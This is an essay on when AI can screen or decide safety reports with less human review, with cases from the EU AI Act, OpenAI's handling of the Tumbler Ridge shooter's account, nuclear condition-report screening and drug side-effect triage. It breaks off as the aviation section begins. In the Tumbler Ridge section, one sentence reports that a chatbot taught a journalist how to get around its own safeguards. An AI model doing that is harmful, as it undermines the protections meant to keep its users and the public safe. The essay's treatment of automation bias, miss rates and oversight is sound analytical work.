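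For rare incidents, that last condition may be too strict. An organisation with only a few investigations a year could never produce convincing evidence, so it would have to reject even an AI that only suggests causes a team might have missed. The amount of evidence required should depend on what the system can do by default, because an automatic closure takes effect unless someone stops it, while a suggestion has no effect if people ignore it. With that adjustment, Green's proposal to examine the whole arrangement before anyone relies on it is still useful. An organisation could run old cases through the proposed process, with deliberate errors in the AI's analysis, and see whether the team catches them.

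Green's criticism also applies less to investigations than to screening. Most of the decisions Green discusses are made by officials about individuals, in courts, welfare offices and similar agencies. A clerk who approves hundreds of scores a day has little chance to disagree with any of them, but a team that interviews witnesses and spends weeks on one incident has its own evidence to check the AI's findings against. The best-supported arrangement for serious investigations is therefore to have the decision made by people who have done some of the work themselves, not by people who only sign an AI-written report.

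### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act takes a position between these views. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

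Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article applies mainly to companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

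"High-risk" is a legal category that does not cover every system that handles serious matters. It includes safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Software that helps a hospital find the causes of an incident is not clearly in either group. If it also evaluated the performance of the staff involved, it might count as an employment use.

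Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. An organisation should check the amended Act before relying on the original dates.

Green's objection partly applies to the article. Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. But requiring that people be able to reverse an output and stop the system is more than a formality, as long as employers also give them the time and authority to do so.

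### The account that OpenAI did not report

Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* reports that the company's automated tools had detected possible misuse of the account to further violence. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that she had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence, and that roughly a dozen employees debated what to do, some of whom urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

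OpenAI considered a referral and decided against it. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes the company's threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. It also said it tries not to refer people too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

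This was a rare, severe decision made on incomplete evidence. A machine flagged the account, and people discussed it and decided, which resembles the arrangement that defenders of human responsibility recommend. Human judgement did not prevent a terrible outcome. But the outcome alone doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable given what the employees knew, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

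The case does not support letting the machine decide instead. It flagged a possible violation of the rules on violence, which does not establish that the account's owner would attack someone. Suppose, for illustration, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that two of the users later attack someone. If the company referred every account, it would report 9,998 people who never would. A better system might reduce that number, but attacks are too rare for anyone to show that it is reliable enough to act alone. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, raises a broader objection in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, warning against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police.

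The rule may have mattered more than who applied it. If a referral requires an imminent threat, worrying conversations without a plan or a date usually won't qualify, whether a person or a machine reads them. Green's approach is the most useful here, although it concerns governments and OpenAI is a private company. Outside reviewers could have examined the threshold in advance and asked whether it should require an imminent threat, what evidence staff could seek in doubtful cases, and whether some response short of a police visit was possible. OpenAI could also have let employees who disagreed with a decision send it to someone outside the company's leadership.

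It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, but the guns were later returned. Tracy Vaillancourt, a University of Ottawa researcher on violence prevention, called the decision a missed opportunity but accepted that protecting users' privacy made it difficult. A warning might have led police to look again at the guns, or they might have added it to what they already knew without acting on it.

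Banning the attacker's first account also failed to keep her off OpenAI's service. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after police released her name, according to *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI has since promised stronger detection and better procedures for contacting police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an American journalist who had revealed some of the attacker's conversations was still seeking answers from the company. According to that report, she had learned from the chatbot how to get around its safeguards.

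In incident review, someone has to test whether a correction works before closing the case. If the correction was to ban an account, that would mean checking whether the same person had returned. A machine could do much of that searching without needing the authority to call the police.

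## Nuclear power: screening condition reports

Nuclear plants are a useful test of these arguments because their staff report almost everything, and very few of the reports matter for safety. Some US plants have used machine learning on these reports since 2019, and at least one lets its system screen some of them without the usual committee.

### The corrective action programme

Workers at US plants write condition reports when they notice problems, which can be anything from a broken office chair to broken piping, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. A single utility may receive 20,000 such reports a year. The corrective action programme takes each one from submission to correction. The worker's manager checks the report, and a screening committee then decides how serious the problem is, which department is responsible for it and what work it requires. A group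 of mid-level and senior managers typically reviews these decisions.

The committee mainly decides whether the report describes a "condition adverse to quality". EPRI's guide defines this as a deficiency, or a departure from a requirement, that could harm people, the environment, the plant's operation or its quality assurance. A leaking seal on an emergency cooling pump would normally qualify, unlike a broken chair. Federal rules (Criterion XVI in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) require plants to identify and correct such conditions promptly. For a "significant condition adverse to quality", the plant must also find the cause, act to prevent recurrence and document both for management. If the committee wrongly classifies a significant condition as minor, the plant may never look for its cause.

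The rule does not define "significant", so plants set the boundary in their own procedures, and their figures are hard to compare. At the company that EPRI calls Utility A, fewer than 1 percent of about 410,000 reports filed since 2017 fell into the three highest severity levels. At the power company Exelon, only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of reports counted as adverse to quality, according to *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021), a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

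Plants use the reports for three other reviews. Staff label them with trend codes to spot recurring problems. Engineers check whether a fault stopped important equipment from doing its job, because a regulation called the Maintenance Rule requires plants to track such failures. Other specialists decide whether the plant must notify the NRC.

### Eight utilities in 2022

EPRI's guide surveyed eight utilities that were using, building or considering automated systems. Three of them (B, C and F) did not reply and had published nothing. The other five had reached very different points:

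| Utility | What it worked on | Position in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Screening and Maintenance Rule reviews | Maintenance Rule system in use since late 2019, screening pilot planned for early 2022 |
| D | Recommending priority, severity and owner | In use since 2020 |
| E | Setting priority | Pilot completed in 2020, not accurate enough to automate |
| G | Trend codes, screening and Maintenance Rule reviews | All trend codes automated since 2019, about 20 percent of reports screened automatically |
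| H | Recommending screening decisions and corrective work | Planning, with a first version due in 2022 |

Utility E's data scientists built a system that assigned the correct priority to about 79 percent of test reports. At a plant where 80 percent of reports belong to the lowest class, always choosing that class would be slightly more accurate. EPRI describes other pilots that attracted interest for being 90 percent accurate, on data where always giving the most common answer would have been 88 percent accurate.

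Utility D, whose costs illustrated the break-even calculation, at first used the system to make recommendations to its screening group. In August 2020 the group started "to grade by exception", presumably looking closely only at results that seemed wrong. The plant also dropped its preliminary screening and the group's meeting. In practice, the system moved from supporting the screeners towards replacing them, since its recommendations took effect unless somebody objected. Because it got severity wrong in about 17 percent of reports, people would have to notice about 1,500 errors a year among 9,000 reports.

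Utility G took automation furthest. Its system made recommendations from autumn 2019 to summer 2021, then began screening about 10 percent of reports on its own, a share that later rose to about 20 percent. The utility reported no errors in severity. The reports the system screens alone skip the screening committee but still go to the management review, so it has replaced only one group of readers.

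The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The system had been screening reports on its own for about a year at most when EPRI published the guide, and the guide doesn't explain how the utility checked the results. The system also handles only the reports it is most confident about, which should include very few serious ones. If one in 1,000 were serious, the 4,000 reports it screens on its own in a year would include only four serious ones it could miss.

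Utility G's Maintenance Rule system has a more cautious design. It can return only "no failure" or "indeterminate", and engineers decide the indeterminate cases. EPRI estimates that it could clear about 40 percent of reviews with almost no errors. It could still miss a failure, but it cannot start unnecessary work by reporting one that didn't happen.

None of the utilities monitored its system as a core piece of company software, although Utility A did monitor and retrain its Maintenance Rule system. Most relied on people to review almost every output. This can catch errors while people are still reading the reports, but it stops working once the plant lets them skip some. EPRI's guide calls monitoring critical, yet also suggests omitting it to save money if the plant takes other precautions. The guide prices a basic monitoring system at about $8,500 a year, so a plant that spends $1 million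 a year on screening has little reason to omit monitoring.

The guide, prepared by the vendor Nuclearn, also reports mixed results from purely in-house projects and suggests hiring a vendor. Utility G built the most advanced system in the survey with its own staff and free software, while Utility E's in-house project fell short. Two cases are too few to show whether building in-house or hiring a vendor is better.

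### Misses and false alarms at Exelon

EPRI's survey gives few figures on missed serious reports, but Exelon's presentation provides them. The design it describes matches the one EPRI attributes to Utility A, so Utility A is probably Exelon.

The system first splits each report into phrases of one to three words and calculates how strongly they point to a real issue. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from past cases, combines these scores with yes-or-no answers from the report form, such as whether the author saw a nuclear safety issue. Alvey and colleagues compared the network alone with a version that also used the text scores directly in the final decision. On test reports, the results were:

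| | Network alone | Combined version |
|---|---|---|
| Real issues missed | 6% | 2% |
| Flags that were false alarms | 3% | 20% |

For every 1,000 real issues, the combined version would catch 40 more and raise about 216 more false alarms, or roughly five for each additional issue caught. This is worthwhile if an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, and the developers chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer issues. False alarms may be more common in live use. Only 0.2 percent of reports contain real issues, so keeping false alarms to a fifth of all flags requires a specificity of about 99.95 percent.

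Reports that the system scores above 80 percent go to a committee, and those scored between 50 and 80 percent go to an engineer. Reports scored below 50 percent get no further review. If the score were a true probability, this rule would be too risky, because it would drop reports with a 49 percent chance of describing a real issue. The rule makes sense only if real issues rarely score below 50 percent, as the 2 percent miss rate suggests. Still, if 0.2 percent of 410,000 reports described real issues, a 2 percent miss rate would leave about 16 of those issues with no further review.

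### MIRACLE and data from several plants

A single plant has few serious reports to learn from, so Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, tried combining data from several plants. Its tool, MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries), estimates how likely a report is to describe a condition adverse to quality. It also groups reports by topic so that staff can look for trends.

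The 2021 presentation compares models trained at two utilities:

| Reports tested | Model from Utility 1 | Model from Utility 2 | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 1's | 84% | 75% | over 85% |
| Utility 2's | 77% | 90% | over 90% |

Each model did worse on the other utility's reports, but neither declined nearly as much as the radiation-oncology models did. Nuclear plants share equipment, regulations and vocabulary, which probably helps. The combined model matched or beat both local models while using fewer fields from the report form. However, these percentages do not separate misses from false alarms, so pooling may have improved results on common reports more than on serious ones.

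*MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, says that the tool performs 5 percent better than others on the market. The page offers licences for sale but does not name the competitors or the measure of performance, so the claim is of little use to a buyer. Idaho National Laboratory has continued this work, and its *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) lists the automation of corrective action programmes among the laboratory's recent research.

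### Which decisions to automate first

EPRI recommends automating trend codes first, then Maintenance Rule reviews, then the check for reports that the NRC must receive, and finally screening itself. This order starts where a failure carries the least operational and regulatory risk. A wrong trend code slightly distorts a later analysis, whereas a wrong safety rating can leave a dangerous fault uncorrected. People already get more than a quarter of trend codes wrong, by the guide's estimate. By the time a plant automates safety ratings, its staff have practised running, checking and repairing an automated system on decisions where mistakes do less harm.

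The order of automation does not always follow how serious the errors are. Within screening, EPRI puts safety significance first and the responsible department third, although departments routinely redirect reports that reach them by mistake. Judging safety significance takes the committee the most effort, so automating it saves more work. The responsible department is also hard to predict because there can be so many; Utility G, for example, has about 325. A plant that cares mainly about avoiding severe errors could reasonably reverse the two.

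For each decision, EPRI proposes five steps:

1. Managers and specialists agree on the data, the decisions to automate and the errors they will accept.
2. Developers test the system on past reports, where its mistakes have no effect.
3. The system makes recommendations while people continue to decide every case.
4. The system decides a small set of reports alone, and people keep checking a random sample.
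5. The plant extends automation as far as the results justify. For trend codes that may mean every report, but screening keeps some human review.

These steps suit rare, severe errors because the system processes many reports before any of its decisions takes effect. But the third step has to last a long time. Utility G's recommendation period covered roughly 35,000 reports. If 1 percent were serious, the system screened about 350 serious reports, and if reviewers found no misses, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 0.9 percent. If only 0.2 percent were serious, it screened 70, and the upper limit would be about 4 percent. Both limits assume that reviewers noticed every miss, but they could see the system's recommendations and may have followed some wrong ones.

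EPRI expects plants to leave significant conditions to people, and says that some plants will use the time they save to discuss these conditions. But the system may fail to recognise a significant condition and so not pass it on. To reduce this risk, EPRI suggests fixed rules that send people any report that mentions safety culture or comes from auditors. It also recommends an emergency stop that returns all screening to people if an update goes wrong.

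### Adoption in 2026

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations in 2026, and most accepted, according to an October IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The plants that accepted do not necessarily use AI to screen condition reports. The article's main example is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon launched in August after a trial at plants run by Constellation Energy.

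NIVA mainly finds information. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one assistant that answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and another for operating experience. Investigators could use the second to check whether the same fault had occurred at another plant, a search they might otherwise skip for lack of time. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the purpose is to help workers do more, never to replace them.

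Nuclearn's products are closer to incident review. The company has more than 65 US partners, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the Spectrum article. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says roughly half the US fleet uses Nuclearn's screening product. Some of those plants may use it only for recommendations.

SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn, says that in one case two Nuclearn tools together automated 87 percent of more than 38,000 condition reports, saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time with 99.95 percent accuracy. The firm does not name the plant, explain how accuracy was measured, or give any figure for serious reports missed.

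Without that figure, the accuracy is weak evidence of safety. The tools handled about 33,000 reports, so 99.95 percent accuracy allows about 17 errors. If 0.2 percent of those reports, or 66, were serious, the tools could have missed a quarter of the serious ones without lowering the stated accuracy, though they may have missed none. The savings are easier to believe, since they come to only about ten minutes a report. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* more modestly assumes about 50 percent automation. At 40 reports a day and 15 minutes each, that would save a plant about 1,800 hours a year.

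### The regulator and its critics

In 2024 the NRC published an assessment, summarised on an agency page last reviewed in November 2026, of whether its rules could accommodate AI. Staff examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded that the existing framework was generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. The corrective action rule, for example, requires plants to identify adverse conditions promptly but does not say that a person must screen the reports. A plant remains responsible for a condition it misses, whether a committee or a program closed the report.

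The NRC is working with France's nuclear regulator and GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation, on using language-processing software to classify event reports, with experts still making the judgements. Exelon's presentation also proposed automated analysis of condition reports to help the NRC plan inspections, which could direct inspectors to the right equipment. But if inspectors relied on the same system as the plant, both could miss a fault that the system overlooked, so inspectors should continue to read some of the original reports.

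Guerra and Khlaaf are more critical of AI in the industry. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), they argue that nuclear paperwork is itself safety work, not just an administrative burden for AI to remove. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms meant to power their data centres. Khlaaf told 404 Media that AI-written safety analyses and an aspiration to keep human intervention below 5 percent in normal operation together showed an effort to remove people from the process.

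Their criticism concerns licensing, in which a company must convince the regulator that a plant is safe, so it applies only partly to condition reports. Classifying a report about a broken chair teaches staff little about reactor safety. But when operators, engineers and maintenance staff discuss a failed pump, one of them may remember a similar fault elsewhere. Without that discussion, the severity score would not reflect the connection. This is a good reason to keep people working on the serious and unfamiliar reports, but a weak reason to make a committee read all 20,000.

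### Automatic reactor shutdown

Nuclear plants have long left a reactor's most urgent safety decision to a machine, but the AI tools now spreading through US plants mostly don't operate the controls. Nuclearn (2026) describes even its new product for diagnosing equipment alarms as helping engineers make a better decision. Lauderdale expects people to remain involved in running plants for a very long time, because a machine's decision could affect the plant's operation.

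A reactor protection system measures quantities such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and temperature, and automatically shuts the reactor down if they pass preset limits. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, it cuts the power that holds up the control rods, which fall into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand.

Replacing human judgement with automatic reactor shutdown is justified even though an error could be catastrophic, because there may be no time for discussion and the decision depends on measurements with agreed limits. Engineers can also test the equipment repeatedly without waiting for real emergencies. A false alarm interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the plant, but it leaves the reactor shut down. Condition reports share few of these features. A report may omit the decisive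 fact, its seriousness is a matter of judgement, and staff usually have hours or days to decide.

Protection systems also combine several measurements. A common arrangement has four channels and acts when any two signal an emergency. If each channel independently fails to respond to a real emergency one time in 1,000, the system fails about four times in a billion, because at least three channels must fail together. If each channel also has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, two or more do so together about six times in a million. This arrangement therefore reduces both misses and false alarms, provided that the channels do not fail for the same reason.

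On 25 February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal. Either one could have shut down the reactor. An operator shut it down by hand about half a minute later. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but staff did not notice because an operator had acted at almost the same moment. No screening system could have flagged that first failure, because nobody had reported it. The NRC afterwards required plants to analyse their records after every unplanned shutdown.

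Nuclear automation may still expand from advice into control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. Unlike an emergency shutdown, a wrong power adjustment can move the reactor away from a safe state, so a system that adjusts power on its own needs separate protection that can shut the reactor down when the controller is wrong.

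## Drug safety: reviewing reports of side effects

Trials test a medicine on selected patients for a limited time, so they can miss rare harms. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale, a task known as pharmacovigilance. As with condition reports at nuclear plants, most reports change nothing by themselves, but a handful together can reveal that a drug is dangerous.

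### From one report to a possible warning

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a woman went to hospital with yellow skin three weeks after starting a new tablet. Whoever receives the report first checks that it is valid. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. Staff then look for duplicates, since the woman's doctor may have reported the same event. They also code the report by replacing "yellow skin" with a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with about 28,000 preferred terms.

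The next step is to judge seriousness. A reaction is serious if it causes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, disability or a birth defect. In the EU, a company has 15 days to pass on a serious report and 90 days for a non-serious one, so misclassifying a serious report as non-serious can delay it by 75 days.

An assessor then considers whether the tablet caused the jaundice. They check whether the jaundice cleared when the woman stopped the tablet, whether it returned if she started again, and whether another drug or an illness could explain it.

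Finally, software searches the whole database for drugs that appear with a reaction unusually often. A common measure is

reporting ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

If 5 of the tablet's 500 reports mention liver failure, compared with 2,000 of a million reports on other drugs, the ratio is 1 percent divided by 0.2 percent, or 5. If two of the five are duplicates, it falls to 3. A high ratio gives experts a reason to look further, which regulators call a signal. It doesn't show that the drug is to blame, because its users may already have had liver disease, or news coverage may have prompted more reports.

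### Many reports and few decisions

EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives figures for the EU's database, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs:

| EudraVigilance in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports on medicines already on sale | 1,765,581 |
| Separate cases they concerned | 1,132,706 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that EMA's safety committee assessed | 60 |
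| Signals that led the committee to recommend new product information | 26 |

The rows don't form a strict sequence. EMA's own reviews cover only medicines authorised centrally for the EU, national authorities contributed 27 of the 60 confirmed signals, and some signals come from the scientific literature.

About three-quarters of the reports in this database were serious in the legal sense, but reports that point to a previously unknown harm are rare. A system that recognised serious reports perfectly would flag most of the database without finding the new harms.

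Even after the first screening, most potential signals are not confirmed. EMA's 1,201 reviews produced 33 of the confirmed signals, or about one for every 36 reviews, as expected from Bayes' rule when real signals are rare. Having drug companies also monitor EudraVigilance for selected substances added little. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, they sent in 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal.

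The final decision can rest on very few cases. Suppose one person in a million normally develops a certain liver disease each month, and a million people take a new drug for a month. Chance alone would produce one case on average, and five or more only about once in 270 such months. Five cases would therefore be strong evidence if the diagnoses, the background rate and the number of users were all correct, but they often aren't. *Trust but Verify*, a 2024 paper on the experience of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that many side effects go unreported, that accurate data on drug use are lacking and that reports often omit clinical details. Experts therefore still judge causation mainly by reading the case reports.

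Researchers are also testing language models on this judgement. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) compares models including GPT-5.4 with three experts on 337 judgements from 55 cases. The paper treats the answer most of the experts chose as correct, so even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with the majority.

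Automation is therefore easier to justify for intake, which has a high volume of cases, than for decisions on signals. There are only 60 such decisions a year, and a wrong one can leave a harmful drug on sale or deprive patients of a useful one. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, likewise finds language models more promising for narrow tasks with checkable answers than for fully autonomous reasoning about drug safety.

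### A Dutch test of automated triage

Lareb, the Dutch centre that collects reports of side effects, still finds most of its signals by having doctors and pharmacists read individual cases. Trained assessors first decide which reports need this clinical review, and the rest go straight into the database. *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* (Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could make that decision.

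The study used 49,928 reports from 2019 to 2022, excluding those about vaccines. Assessors had sent 36.5 percent of the included reports for clinical review. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which used details such as the drug, the patient's age, the number of reactions and the length of the free text. On the test reports, it had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for Lareb's earlier model, though that model used a different definition of an important report.

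Lieber and colleagues give a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 86.4 percent, a precision (positive predictive value) of 89.3 percent and an accuracy of 84.8 percent. These three figures don't fit together if the first two describe the reports that needed review. They do fit if they describe the reports that didn't:

| | If recall and precision describe reports needing review | If they describe the other reports |
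|---|---|---|
| Reports needing review in the test | 5,602 | 5,602 |
| Missed | about 760 (14%) | about 1,010 (18%) |
| False alarms | about 580 | about 1,320 |
| Implied accuracy | 91.2% | 84.8% |

The model therefore probably missed 18 percent of the reports that needed review. The paper doesn't show how many of the missed reports were serious.

A missed report would still enter the database, where the statistical search might pick it up later. But that search needs a minimum number of cases, while a clinician can become suspicious after one or two. If five reports describe a new harm and the model has an 18 percent chance of missing each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one goes unread. The model may also miss several of them together, since all five name the same drug and the drug's name was among the model's most important inputs.

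Lieber and colleagues chose the alert threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which made misses more likely than they needed to be. With 36.5 percent of reports needing review, this choice treats one miss as equal to about 1.7 false alarms (63.5 divided by 36.5). A false alarm only takes up some of an assessor's reading time, so a lower threshold would make more sense.

The model may also do worse on new reports than it did on old ones. Long texts were a strong clue that a report needed review, partly because Lareb asks for more information about interesting cases and adds the answers to the text. New reports don't have these additions yet. Lieber and colleagues recommend using the model to rank reports that people still review, which fits these results. They also suggest that Lareb could review only the highest-ranked reports if it received more than its staff could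 handle. The model would then replace the assessors for all the other reports, so Lareb would first need to know what the model misses.

### Blocking errors that must never happen

Hospitals call some errors "never events" because proper safeguards should always prevent them. Hakim and colleagues apply the idea to language model errors, such as inventing a drug name in a side-effect report, which could lead investigators to examine the wrong medicine.

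The team, from the drug company GSK and universities, trained a small language model to translate Japanese reports into English. GSK paid for the work. Drug-safety experts checked 210 of the model's reports and found only 35 percent clinically accurate. Sixty percent contained a wrong drug name or wrong information about a drug, and 71 percent had a wrong or missing reaction or outcome. Bilingual reviewers also judged only 60 percent of a contractor's human translations correct. Current models would probably translate much better, but the team's safeguard works with any model.

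The safeguard is a "hard" check, meaning that it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. It works in three steps:

1. A program searches the Japanese report for every drug name in GSK's dictionary, which links brand names to generic ones.
2. It searches the English version in the same way.
3. It compares the two lists. If a name is on only one of them, the report leaves the normal process for correction or human review.

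If the Japanese text mentions only ibuprofen and the English text mentions ibuprofen and warfarin, the program stops the report, even if the translation is fluent. The same comparison catches a drug that the model left out.

In a random sample of 20 of the 210 reports, the check caught every drug name the model had invented. Even 20 catches out of 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of about 14 percent, so this result doesn't rule out misses. The check's logic is a better reason for confidence, because the program must find the mismatch if an invented name is in the dictionary, correctly spelled, and absent from the source.

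That guarantee is narrow because the check can miss a misspelled name or a drug that isn't in the dictionary. It also passes a translation that gives ibuprofen as the cause of a reaction when the source gives an antibiotic, as long as both drugs appear in both texts. The same kind of check worked less well for reactions. The program found many mismatches even in the human translations, probably because people describe side effects in everyday words that don't match the dictionary.

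The team also tried "soft" checks, which estimate how likely an error is. One measured how much a new document differed from past reports, to keep irrelevant documents out. It separated real reports from 25 other texts, such as Wikipedia articles and fake case reports, with an AUROC of 0.80. Another measured the model's uncertainty about each word, but the clinically accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty than the inaccurate ones. If GSK had sent only the uncertain translations to people, many of the worst translations would have gone unreviewed.

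A hard check is therefore most useful where an organisation can define the forbidden error exactly and list the terms involved. The check catches errors that would otherwise stay hidden, though each one then causes a delay and some human work. An organisation still needs other ways to find errors it cannot specify in advance.

### How the CIOMS report ties human involvement to risk

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is the main international guidance on using AI to monitor drug safety. It comes from a working group of regulators, companies and academics at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), and it isn't legally binding.

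Under the guidance, the level of oversight depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and on whether the AI acts unchecked. Overlooking a duplicate report in a huge database has little effect on patients, for example, but detecting a very serious side effect late, when many people take the drug, could be disastrous. The guidance also reproduces an FDA grid with similar axes, "decision consequence" and "model influence". Decision consequence is close to error severity, and model influence rises as a system moves from supporting human decisions to replacing them.

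CIOMS describes three forms of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. With a "human on the loop", the system decides and people monitor it. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system. A company can check a large share of the output at first, then less as evidence of good performance builds up.

If a system for recognising serious reports starts missing some, CIOMS suggests that people review everything it classes as non-serious until they understand the problem. This is sensible, but it could take many reviewers. EudraVigilance received about 435,000 non-serious reports in 2025, so people checking that many would have to read about 1,200 a day. A company that had dismissed its reviewers couldn't do this, which is a reason to include some spare staff in the cost of automation.

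CIOMS warns that automation bias limits human oversight, and that people are more likely to miss an AI's errors when these are very rare. But it sets no maximum miss rate or audit sample size, because the working group expected detailed rules to become outdated quickly. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same system, since each would have to estimate how much harm a miss would do and choose its own limits.

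### Annex 22 and generative AI

The EU has considered a stricter approach for medicine manufacturing. Annex 22, a planned addition to its rules on good manufacturing practice, would apply to systems used in factories, such as one that decides whether a batch of tablets passes inspection. It would not apply to side-effect reports.

The July 2025 draft covers only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft states that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that it does not rule them out for non-critical ones.

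The ban may not remain in the final text of Annex 22. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed prohibiting particular technologies and wanted rules based on how critical each use is. In notes on a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected the final text by the end of 2026. It then held a workshop on the question in June and July. The annex was still a draft in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

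A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, which makes a past test less informative about its next answer. That is a fair argument for the ban, but a fixed model can still be consistently wrong, for example by overlooking one kind of cracked tablet every time.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the draft requires companies to prove their test data are independent of the training data, which is hard when nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on. If this requirement stays, lifting the ban may change little. Companies can get round the problem by testing the model on cases that arose after its developer released it.

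EMA also plans to work with its safety committee on separate question-and-answer guidance about AI in pharmacovigilance. That guidance will be more directly relevant to side-effect reports than Annex 22 is.

### Regulators' own tools

EMA mostly uses software to help its reviewers choose where to look, and the reviewers decide whether a signal is real. In 2025, EMA generated 14,555 statistical reports covering 2,799 substances, which its staff and national authorities screened for signals. PV Signal, a new tool for this work, went live in December 2025 for EMA and a few national users.

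On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. The FDA says it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of $37 million a year, and expects to save $120 million over five years. The old cost works out at about $6 a report, but that is for running the databases, so it is a poor guide to the cost of expert review.

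CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reports that AI will power the system, and criticises the launch because it is unclear how anyone will assess the credibility of reports or verify them in real time. This concern is reasonable because people can mistake a newly published report for proof that a drug or vaccine caused an injury, before an expert has checked for duplicates or other explanations. But faster publication could help outside researchers notice a harm sooner, so the FDA would do better to mark unreviewed reports clearly than to hold them all back.

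The risk of using AI to review side-effect reports depends on its task. If it only groups similar reports or improves searches, experts can still find what it misses. If it decides which reports experts read, the FDA needs to measure how many important ones it misses. US law requires the FDA to screen the database and publish a list of potential safety signals, but that list may omit a harm the software never flags.

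## Aviation: reviewing reports and acting in emergencies

Aviation analysts review incident reports over days or weeks, as those in nuclear power and drug safety do. But an aircraft emergency can leave a person only seconds to respond, and in some such cases a machine may act alone.

### How NASA screens pilots' reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

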